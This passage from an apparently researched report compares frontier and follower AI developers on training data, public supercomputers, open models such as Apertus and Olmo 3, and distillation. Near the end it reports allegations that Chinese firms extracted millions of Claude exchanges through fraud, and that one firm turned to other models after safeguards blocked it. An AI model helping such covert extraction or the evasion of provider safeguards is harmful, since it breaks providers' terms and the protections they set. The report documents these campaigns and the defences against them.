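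Lambert and Brand had a different impression. When they visited Chinese developers in April 2026, they were surprised by how little outside data the companies seemed to use, and by July they were hearing that this had begun to change. Brand warned that the developers may not have told them everything. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but neither supports a lasting barrier. If Moonshot bought little data, it came within months of the frontier without it. If it bought a lot, American suppliers were willing to sell. (Distillation may also have replaced some purchases.)

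Expert data can also leak. In March 2026 a hacking group claimed to have stolen four terabytes from Mercor, and someone allegedly offered the data for $1 million. *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* (Kannegieter, 2026) compares that price with the more than $1.5 million Mercor pays its contractors every day. It is unclear how much of the stolen material was training data rather than personal files and source code. Meta paused its work with Mercor soon afterwards, reportedly because it was concerned that the theft had exposed developers' methods.

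In July, Lambert estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by three to five months. That gap reflects all the leaders' advantages, including computing power, so private data probably accounts for only part of it. However, the usual benchmarks may not cover the areas where expert data helps most. Lambert thinks much of the value of Claude and GPT comes from many less common tasks. Brand, who used Kimi K3 for programming, found its code simpler and easier to read, but said OpenAI's Codex caught unusual cases that K3 had missed.

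Followers also depend on suppliers' willingness to sell. The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China but places no comparable limits on training data. A change in that policy could close the market to Chinese developers, and Micro1 says it already refuses to sell to them.

An advantage is more likely to last when only one company can supply the data. Salesforce knows how people use its software better than anyone who builds a copy, and it can choose which developers to work with. Anthropic has worked with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent. A developer without permission can still build an imitation shop for its model to practise in, but it won't have Amazon's records of what real customers did.

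## What academic and public computing can train

Universities and public institutes can download enough free text to train a mid-tier model, but most of their researchers have far too few chips to do it. A few public supercomputers are large enough, so a university that wants to build a model from scratch needs a large share of one for weeks or months.

### What most researchers have

Developers train models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about how many GPUs they could use for an experiment. The typical answer was four, for a few days at a time. Of those who responded, 85% had no money to rent cloud computers, and 10% had access to Nvidia's H100, then the newest data-centre chip. In addition, 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't run a job on several machines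 at once, which makes it hard to train models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

The sample was small and came through social media and word of mouth, but a much larger study found the same number. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used thousands. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, and when Hao and colleagues checked with first authors, 46% had used more than their paper reported, so the true median may be somewhat higher than four.

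Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long four GPUs would take to train a model. They timed a few training steps on each type of chip and scaled the results up to a full run. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, would take 18 days on four A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Pythia-6.9B would take 170 days. The larger model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 1.2×10^22 FLOP. The smallest mid-tier run uses 80 times as much compute and would take the same four chips about 37 years.

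Few academics try. In the survey, 17% pretrained models of their own, all with under a billion parameters, while most adapted or ran existing ones. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia. (It also gives the four-GPU and 85% figures, but they match the 2024 survey, so they don't confirm it.)

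University computing centres have larger machines, though many suit other kinds of science better than AI training. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) counts 87 clusters (groups of linked computers) at German universities and colleges. Fourteen were among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in November 2025, and only five of those relied mainly on GPUs. Ten of the 87 clusters serve particular research groups, and access to twelve requires a proposal reviewed by other scientists.

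### Getting time on a public supercomputer

Companies now own most of the world's large AI computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that their share of total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The shift may be even larger, since companies are less likely to publish details of their machines. Public capacity probably still grew, because the total grew so fast. Public institutions can also rent computing from companies.

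Several public machines use Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, so their sizes are easy to compare. The table shows how long each would take to train a model like Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, and to complete a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, about the compute used for Grok 4. The estimates assume that one team has the whole machine, that every chip works as fast as those used for Apertus, and that interruptions waste the same share of time as they did in that run.

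| Machine | Chips | Run like Apertus | Run of 5×10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 15 days | 3.3 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 34 days | 7.5 years |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 | 60 days | 13 years |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 68 days | 15 years |

All four could train a mid-tier model in a few months at most. But their operators serve many users and usually divide the time into much smaller portions. The University of Bristol opened Isambard-AI in July 2025 with £225 million of government money. It has offered new projects up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), whereas training Apertus took about 6 million GPU-hours.

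The European Union has chosen 19 "AI factories", centres that combine a supercomputer with staff who help people use it. A company can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours through a fast application route and must make a fuller case for more. The EU also plans a handful of "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In February 2026 Thomas Schulthess, who directs the Swiss supercomputing centre, said the supercomputers Alps and JUPITER were both reaching their limits, according to Blick's *Schweiz lanciert neue Apertus-Version im Frühling*. He wanted countries to pool their efforts instead of each building alone.

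Japan has gone further in reserving part of a machine for one team. The ABCI supercomputer belongs to a national research institute, which normally charges users for their time. In 2023, before the current version of ABCI opened, the institute invited language-model projects to apply for exclusive use of part of the machine for up to 60 days.

The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024. It has no large machine of its own. Researchers submit proposals, and the programme gives them time on existing government-funded computers or credits from cloud companies. This arrangement suits many small projects better than one large training run.

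The Department of Energy has much bigger machines. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has over 37,000 AMD chips, each with less than half the nominal speed of a Hopper chip. A yearly competition called INCITE awards up to 60% of the time on the department's leading machines to large projects from any field of science, so a language-model team competes with physicists and climate researchers. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip has a little over twice the nominal speed of a Hopper chip, so Solstice could do a run of 5×10^26 FLOP in about four months if one project used the whole machine.

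### Apertus

Apertus is the clearest example of a public institution giving one team the computing time it needed. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) developed two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained each on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,800 languages and published the data, code and parameters (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

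Training the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours over several months, on 2,048 and later 4,096 chips. At full speed, each chip processed 723 tokens a second, so 4,096 chips could process 15 trillion tokens in 59 days. The team thinks repeating the run would realistically take about 90 days, allowing for failures and restarts.

CSCS set aside about 6,000 of Alps' 10,752 chips for machine learning and gave large jobs their own queue, with spare chips. No job could run for more than 48 hours, so a run of several months had to be a chain of jobs. Each job queued the next as soon as it had started properly, and saved the state of the model shortly before its time ran out. It also saved a copy every 250 adjustments to the model, or roughly every 24 minutes at full speed, so a crash destroyed little work. CSCS could postpone software updates on these chips while updating the rest of Alps.

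The Swiss state paid for most of this through CSCS, which granted the computing time. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website also lists Swisscom, a telecommunications company, as a strategic partner.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B is an unusually fair comparison for Apertus because it has the same number of parameters, about the same number of training tokens and almost the same training compute (6.9×10^24 FLOP, against the Swiss team's estimate of 6.74×10^24 for Apertus). Meta released it in December 2024, nine months before Apertus. Qwen2.5-72B is even older. The table gives percentages from the Swiss team's own tests and includes Olmo 2, an earlier fully open model from Ai2.

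| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Olmo 2 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 77.9 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 94.8 | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 | 44.3 |
| Programming, ten attempts (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 69.0 |
| Regional knowledge, 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
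| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 62.2 |

Apertus was well behind both commercial models, even on questions about Switzerland, but it translated better than Llama between German and all six written varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language. Its advantage over other fully open models was in languages. Olmo 2 did better at maths and English exam questions with less than half as many parameters.

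### Olmo 3

Ai2's largest recent model is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ai2 released it in December 2025 as an update to Olmo 3 Think, from the month before. The 32-billion-parameter base model was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining, which comes to 1.1×10^24 FLOP, just above the lower limit for a mid-tier model.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s that Ai2 had dedicated to the project. That is at most 1.4 million GPU-hours, or about $4 million at $3 per GPU-hour. The total excludes earlier experiments and the extra training for version 3.1.

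Post-training also took a lot of computing power. To find a good setting for just one of its stages, Ai2 tried four values at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The search used about 37,000 GPU-hours, which would take a researcher with the typical four GPUs more than a year.

The result was the best fully open model of its size on the developers' tests. Although it trained on less than a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, it roughly matched that model in competition mathematics. It did worse than Qwen3 on questions that need broad knowledge. Stanford found it comparable to Grok 4 on several benchmarks, which probably reflects the same strength in reasoning.

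Ai2, a nonprofit founded by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, has combined several kinds of support. For the first model in the series, *OLMo* (2024) credits Harvard's Kempner Institute, the chip maker AMD and the Finnish computing centre CSC, which gave access to LUMI, a publicly funded supercomputer. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised Ai2 $75 million for open models, and Nvidia promised another $77 million. A nonprofit with its own cluster can start a training run when it is ready, while a team that depends on a grant or a company's donation has to fit the run into the time it gets, and the donor may not renew.

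Ai2 has since released much smaller models too. *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, for researchers who want to use modest computing power to study how models learn.

### Soofi S and the next Apertus

Soofi S, the 2026 model that the German government paid for, needed less computing power than either because it uses so few parameters per token. Its pretraining took about a thirteenth as many FLOP as Apertus 70B's. At the speed of the Swiss chips, it would take about 450,000 GPU-hours, though mixture-of-experts models often use chips less efficiently. Deutsche Telekom announced in late 2025 that it would rent the consortium more than 1,000 Nvidia chips, and 1,000 chips would complete 450,000 GPU-hours in about three weeks.

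Soofi S's lead over Apertus 70B in German suggests that a smaller, newer model can make up for having far less computing power, even if training on reworded test questions explains part of the lead. Both models are public, so the comparison doesn't show that Soofi S was close to the best commercial models of 2026.

The Swiss team is now training a much larger successor to Apertus 1.5, which added images, audio and step-by-step reasoning in July 2026 without a completely new design. According to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*, the training uses thousands of GPUs at Alps, and the team aims to release the new version in early 2027. It should be better at programming, mathematics and multi-step tasks, and cost about as much to run as before.

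Assodigitale's *Apertus resta un modello di ricerca* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the Italian newspaper Linkiesta, gives a planned size of 500 to 700 billion parameters for the new model. Imanol Schlag, who helps lead the project, reportedly said that the available machines don't allow anything bigger. The model will be a mixture of experts, so its total size is a poor guide to how much computation its training will take. DeepSeek-V3 is in the same size range but took half as many FLOP to train as Apertus 70B.

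### A run 80 times larger

By the 6ND rule (6 FLOP per parameter per token), training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3×10^24 FLOP. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP is about 80 times larger. If the smaller run took 90 days on the 4,096 chips that trained Apertus, the larger one would take almost 20 years on them.

To finish in 90 days, the Swiss team would need about 325,000 chips of the same kind, or 30 machines the size of Alps. The team estimates that each chip draws 560 watts during training, so the chips alone would draw 182 megawatts, compared with 2.3 megawatts for the original run. Newer chips would reduce the number needed. But adding chips lowers efficiency, because they spend more time exchanging results. With the amount of text per adjustment held constant, the team got 80% of the ideal speed at 4,096 chips, and the percentage would probably be lower at 325,000.

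The larger run would also need more text. At Apertus's ratio of 214 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 620 billion parameters and train on 134 trillion tokens, far more than anyone has disclosed using. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 41 trillion tokens. A public institute that got the chips would have the same difficulty finding enough text as a frontier company.

Under the fitted values from Hoffmann and colleagues, training with 80 times the computing power lowers the predicted loss only slightly, from 1.86 for the Apertus run to 1.78 for the larger run at 20 tokens per parameter. That small drop could still matter a great deal in practice.

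### What held the projects back

The amount of text wasn't the main problem for Apertus. Its developers planned to train on 9 trillion tokens and extended this to 15 trillion during the run. They used only data they considered permissible, and about 40% of the pretraining text was in languages other than English. Those choices may have lowered the model's English scores somewhat, although the earlier experiment with opt-outs found little loss of general ability.

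A lack of chips also can't explain why Apertus did so much worse than Llama with almost the same number of FLOP. The Swiss team that trained Apertus used its chips about as efficiently as a good commercial developer. DeepSeek put the cost of V3 at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour, which implies 2.8 million GPU-hours. V3's training therefore averaged about 1.2×10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, compared with 1.1×10^18 for Apertus.

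A more likely cause is that the team had too little time for experiments. Before post-training, Apertus 70B averaged 58.9 on tests of factual knowledge, only two points more than the 8-billion-parameter version, though training it took nearly nine times as much computation. Llama's pretrained 70-billion-parameter model averaged 66.7. Developers normally reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, near the end of training and expect a clear improvement, but the larger Apertus improved little. The team suspects that the rate had been too low throughout training, but its tight schedule left no time to test other values at full scale. The team had 17 core members and about 70 other contributors, many of whom presumably had other research to do.

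The schedule also affected which methods the team used. The team considered a mixture of experts but hadn't tested it enough to risk using it. It also tried storing numbers in a more compact format, which made training 26% faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply and the team had to switch back. A company that trains a new model every few months can apply what it learns from such failures to the next one, but the final run for Apertus 70B was the largest job that Alps had ever done.

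Post-training was another weakness. The first Apertus wasn't trained on tasks with automatic checks, which had helped most of its competitors in maths and programming. Hernández-Cano and colleagues name this as one reason for its weak results in those subjects. Later versions can partly fill this gap, since many such tasks are free. Records of real use are harder to get. Since September 2026 the Swiss company Proton has offered Apertus 1.5 in its chatbot, and Blick reports that users can choose to share their conversations anonymously with the researchers.

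Ai2 had free tasks and experience with post-training, so computing power probably limited Olmo 3 more. Public collections had enough text to double its training set to 11 trillion tokens, but training on the extra text would have taken its 1,024 chips roughly another seven weeks. *Olmo 3* also mentions that unstable machines stretched one 18-hour search for good settings over several days. Soofi S's developers repeated good German text heavily, which suggests it was their scarcest input.

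### What these models are for

The builders of Apertus have said they don't want to compete with the big American AI companies. Several organisations use it for work where they want to keep control of their data. DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino runs it on site to translate confidential government documents. Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, uses it to draft a daily newsletter and to search cantonal parliament records for changes in politicians' positions. Medical researchers have built an open health care model on top of Apertus.

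However, an organization can keep its documents on site with any open-weight model, and Ticino could have downloaded a stronger one from Meta or Alibaba. The better reasons for a public model are that outsiders can inspect its training data, it may serve small languages such as Romansh, and no foreign company or government can stop the next version, although the Swiss still depend on Nvidia for the chips. Schlag told a conference in Zurich in October 2026 that access to foreign AI isn't guaranteed. As an example, Blick cites Anthropic blocking access to Claude that June because of US export controls.

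It is too early to say how much people rely on Apertus. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports four million downloads but also weaknesses on key tasks that make the model less competitive. One organisation can account for many downloads, and many people who download a model never use it.

For researchers, a fully open model can be more useful than a stronger closed one. The Swiss team put passages from old books into the training text up to 128 times and then checked whether the model repeated them word for word. It generally didn't, because the team's training method hides some tokens from the model's predictions. The exceptions were mostly famous works, such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, because slightly different versions of them also appeared elsewhere in the data. The researchers could find that cause only because they could search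 all 15 trillion training tokens.

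## Learning from stronger models and from open weights

A team that can't afford the experiments behind a leading model can still learn from the finished model. It can train its own model on the leading model's answers, which is one form of distillation, or download a model whose parameters are public and continue training it.

### How distillation passes on a skill

In its original form, distillation trains a "student" model to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. For a sentence beginning "The capital of Australia is", a web page supplies one continuation, Canberra. A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 5% and Melbourne 2%, so the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible. Companies can easily do this with their own models. Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one, and according to Epoch AI the smaller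 models were trained on as much data as the larger one.

Outsiders usually get only the teacher model's finished text. They send the teacher questions, discard the bad answers and train the student to predict the good ones, token by token. The current dispute is mostly about this simpler method. A teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts, which replaces some of the work developers would otherwise buy from human experts.

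The student saves computation because it doesn't have to search for a solution. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 5,000 tokens. It would write about 5 million tokens by trial and error before its first success. Generating each token takes two operations per parameter, so the search takes 10 million operations per parameter. Training on one correct solution from a teacher takes six operations per parameter for each token, or 30,000 in total, which is over 300 times less. The solution also shows every step, whereas a reward only indicates whether the whole attempt worked. The student's developer also avoids paying for most of the failed experiments that came before the teacher.

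Distillation takes little text. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons before it answers, along with smaller models distilled from it. Epoch AI estimates that the smaller models were trained on about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on those tokens once takes 7.7×10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule, about 0.02% of the compute used to pretrain it. At $15 per million tokens, the price in Mechanize's example, 4 billion tokens would cost $60,000. The same money would buy between 30 and 300 expert-written tasks.

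But the student models had already been pretrained. Most were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had trained on trillions of tokens. Distillation on this scale replaces expensive post-training data but does little about a shortage of pretraining text, so it counts mainly against the access view. If a company spends a billion dollars on expert data, anyone who trains on its model's answers can get part of what the model learned.

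### How large the effect is

In an unusually direct comparison, DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers and another by trial and error with rewards. The table shows results from DeepSeek's R1 paper for both copies and for smaller models trained on R1's answers, as percentages on competition maths (AIME), a broader set of maths problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

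| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 32B, trial and error | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

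On AIME, even the distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat the much larger model trained with reinforcement learning. Training the larger model for longer might have narrowed the gap.

Epoch AI estimated that an ordinary model would need several times as much pretraining compute to match the distilled models on GPQA, but orders of magnitude more on MATH. The two estimates differ too much to be a good guide to general ability, so Epoch AI also looked for broader comparisons. Ai2's Olmo 3 needed only a sixth as many tokens as its rivals, but other improvements also helped, so distillation accounts for at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models it distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. From these comparisons, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows the computing gap several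 times over but less than tenfold.

(Epoch AI describes the R1 students as having learned from the teacher's full probabilities. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on written examples, so an outsider who could see R1's answers could have done the same.)

### Where it stops helping

As students get smaller, they lose some skills much faster than others. From the 32-billion-parameter student to the 1.5-billion-parameter one, the AIME score falls by 44 points and the MATH score by only 10. Factual knowledge probably declines most, because a few billion tokens contain only a small part of what the teacher learned from trillions, and a small model has less room to store it. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of recall. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its broad abilities.

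Imitation also gives a student model little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, because the examples come from a teacher that makes different ones. To build a model that reasons well in many kinds of training environment, a developer still needs the environments and enough computing power for large-scale training with rewards. Epoch AI cites Lambert for this point and concludes that distillation can't fully explain how followers' models learn to reason.

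Distillation also helps less as a follower approaches the leader, because there are fewer problems that the teacher can solve and the student can't. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would copy the errors too. It can overtake the teacher if the developer keeps only answers that pass a check, combines several teachers or continues training with rewards, but then the developer is paying for some of the search again. The leading company has no stronger outside model to learn from, so distillation doesn't relieve a shortage of data at the frontier.

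### What developers allow

AI companies routinely distill their own models, as Anthropic acknowledges. The owner of an open-weight model can also let others distill it. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone train other models on its output.

Companies that sell access to closed models usually forbid customers from using the models' answers to build competing ones, so a developer that does this breaks a contract. Copyright may give the provider little help, since American law generally doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without human authorship. Anthropic defines "illicit distillation" in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as covert, unauthorised extraction on an industrial scale, and says that fraud typically makes it possible.

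### The accusations against Chinese companies

In a memo sent to the US House committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to TechInformed. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese companies had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms. Anthropic attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming, reasoning and using software tools.

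Anthropic's September report gives much larger numbers, which add up to about 190 million exchanges:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 0.4 |

The periods differ too much to rank the companies. DeepSeek's daily rate, for instance, was over three times Moonshot's. The American think tank SCSP points out in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that no one has independently verified the counts. Adding up Anthropic's successive announcements would also count some exchanges twice, because the company had already attributed 28.8 million to Alibaba for a period that ran into June.

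An exchange with Claude doesn't necessarily become a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. In Moonshot's case, it claims only that the company saved at least some of them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its research software.

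The amount of text is even less certain. Epoch AI guessed that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens, based on 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. It agreed with Lambert that this much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training. At the same rate, 190 million exchanges would be 1.9 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February count would be only 1.5 billion, less than half of what the R1 students trained on.

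Also in September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but call these campaigns the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which don't measure how much the resulting models improved.

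Some of the models the agencies name don't fit the dates they give. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek had released V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the period would still be wrong.

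The agencies also criticise DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million for V3 because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. A few billion tokens bought at ordinary prices would have added little to the total. The figure also excludes the cost of earlier experiments, which was probably much larger.

All the accusers have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China. In its February post, it argued that Chinese progress doesn't show those limits have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The agencies present distillation as a threat to American technological leadership.

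Babu, in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*, reports for Reuters that the accused companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, did not immediately respond to requests for comment. DeepSeek had denied an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed the company's paper on R1. It told the referees that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although the web text used in its training might have included some of their output. That denial doesn't cover anything DeepSeek did in 2026.

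### How much distillation contributed to Kimi K3

The agencies claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's report from the same month gives this little support. Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. It says Moonshot sent the vast majority of forwarded requests to Opus, an older line of models. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 dates from June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last part of K3's training. Moonshot could still have used answers from older Claude models earlier in training.

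Lambert wrote in Interconnects, days after K3's release, that distillation contributed little to the model. His view rests largely on how good K3 is. It came second on Vals AI's general index and third on Artificial Analysis's, and he thinks a company needs the same engineering skill as OpenAI or Anthropic to get that far. But the models ahead of K3 on the Artificial Analysis index were Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model distilled well from those two would also finish just behind them. K3's new architecture is better evidence for his view, since Moonshot couldn't have obtained it from Claude's answers. Lambert was also writing two months before the September accusations, and he has built open models himself and wants them to succeed.

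Just Security takes the opposing view that Chinese efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which leaves open how much other factors contributed. Epoch AI mentions other evidence from researchers who trace models' ancestry by the words and phrases they overuse. This evidence suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's output to Google's, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give it.

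The evidence for large-scale copying is much stronger than the evidence that it had a large effect. Anthropic says its own experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but it published no figures. Only Moonshot could measure the effect on K3, by repeating the post-training without any answers from American models.

### Starting from open weights

A builder who downloads a model gets the results of its pretraining without paying for the training. Epoch AI lists the weights of Kimi K2.5 as free for unrestricted use and estimates that training the model took 5.8×10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as Apertus 70B. But licences can change between versions, and Epoch AI lists the original Kimi K2 as restricted.

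An ordinary university group can build a reasoning model by combining a downloaded model with distillation. One pass over 4 billion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.7×10^20 FLOP, or roughly 150 GPU-hours at the speed of the Swiss chips, so four such chips would need less than two days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that pretraining a model of that size would take 170 days on four older chips. However, the group can't easily add knowledge that the model didn't learn in pretraining.

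### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures the capability lag with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025. By these scores alone, K2.6 was five months behind on the day it came out. The lag then grows by a day every day unless a better open model appears.

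Epoch AI repeats this calculation for each day and takes the average. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it resamples the benchmark results many times, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, this rule gives an average lag of four months. Simply requiring the open model to have a higher score gives six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore a low estimate of the lag.

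Epoch AI had earlier estimated, in October 2025, a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The increase to 8 points is within the margin of error (90% interval 7 to 11).

Epoch AI has also compared Chinese with American models, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the seven-month average doesn't mean that Chinese models are further behind than open ones. The averages for Chinese and open models use different rules and cover different years, and the Chinese one includes the slow start.

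Another method measures the lag on each benchmark separately, as the time between the first closed model passing a score threshold, such as 40%, and the first open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them the following January, a lag of 4.3 months for each. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 thresholds, the recent lag is 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private.

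| Comparison | When a follower has caught up | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | It beats the older model in at least 5% of samples | 4 months |
| The same models and dates | Its score is higher | 6 months |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Its score is within one point | 7 months |
| Open and closed models on public tests | It passes the same mark | 4–6 months |
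| Open and closed models on private tests | It passes the same mark | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private tests most likely arises because developers of open models train harder towards the public ones, deliberately or not. Epoch AI warns that its index may understate the lag for this reason. Another possible explanation is that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep questions secret, and those companies' software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. Several of the private tests aren't completely private. The lag could be even longer on ordinary work, because closed developers have more business customers and more feedback from real use.

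Kimi K3 is too recent to be included in any of these averages. SCSP cites index scores of 158 for K3 and 163 for Claude Fable 5. On Epoch AI's earlier list, the first models above 158 were versions of GPT-5.5, from 23 April, so K3 was about three months behind when Moonshot announced it. That gap is at the short end of Lambert's estimate of three to five months, although scores from different editions of the index may not match exactly.

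One strong release doesn't establish a trend. SCSP's approximate readings put the gap for Chinese models at 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, just after R1, and 9 points in November 2025. The five-point gap between Fable 5 and K3 is in the middle of the recent range.

### If the leaders restrict access

A company can prevent distillation almost completely by not selling a model. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which the public can't use. But a company that withholds a model gives up most of the revenue from it, and followers may just switch to another company's models. After Anthropic's safeguards thwarted Zhipu's attempt to learn cybersecurity skills from Fable, Zhipu turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

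Milder measures make the answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies suggest giving suspected distillers shallower reasoning, answers in inconsistent styles or a weaker model, without telling them. An honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers and might never find out why. Adding random noise to the output also makes copying harder but can reduce accuracy.

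How much difference restrictions would make depends on which side is right about Kimi K3. Suppose every leading company waited six months before selling a new model. Followers would fall nearly six months further behind if distillation is the core of their strategy, but would hardly slow down if Lambert is right. Public measurements might not show the change at all, because they only include models that outsiders can test. Followers could even appear to be catching up, since the best released models would be older.

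### If the followers stop publishing

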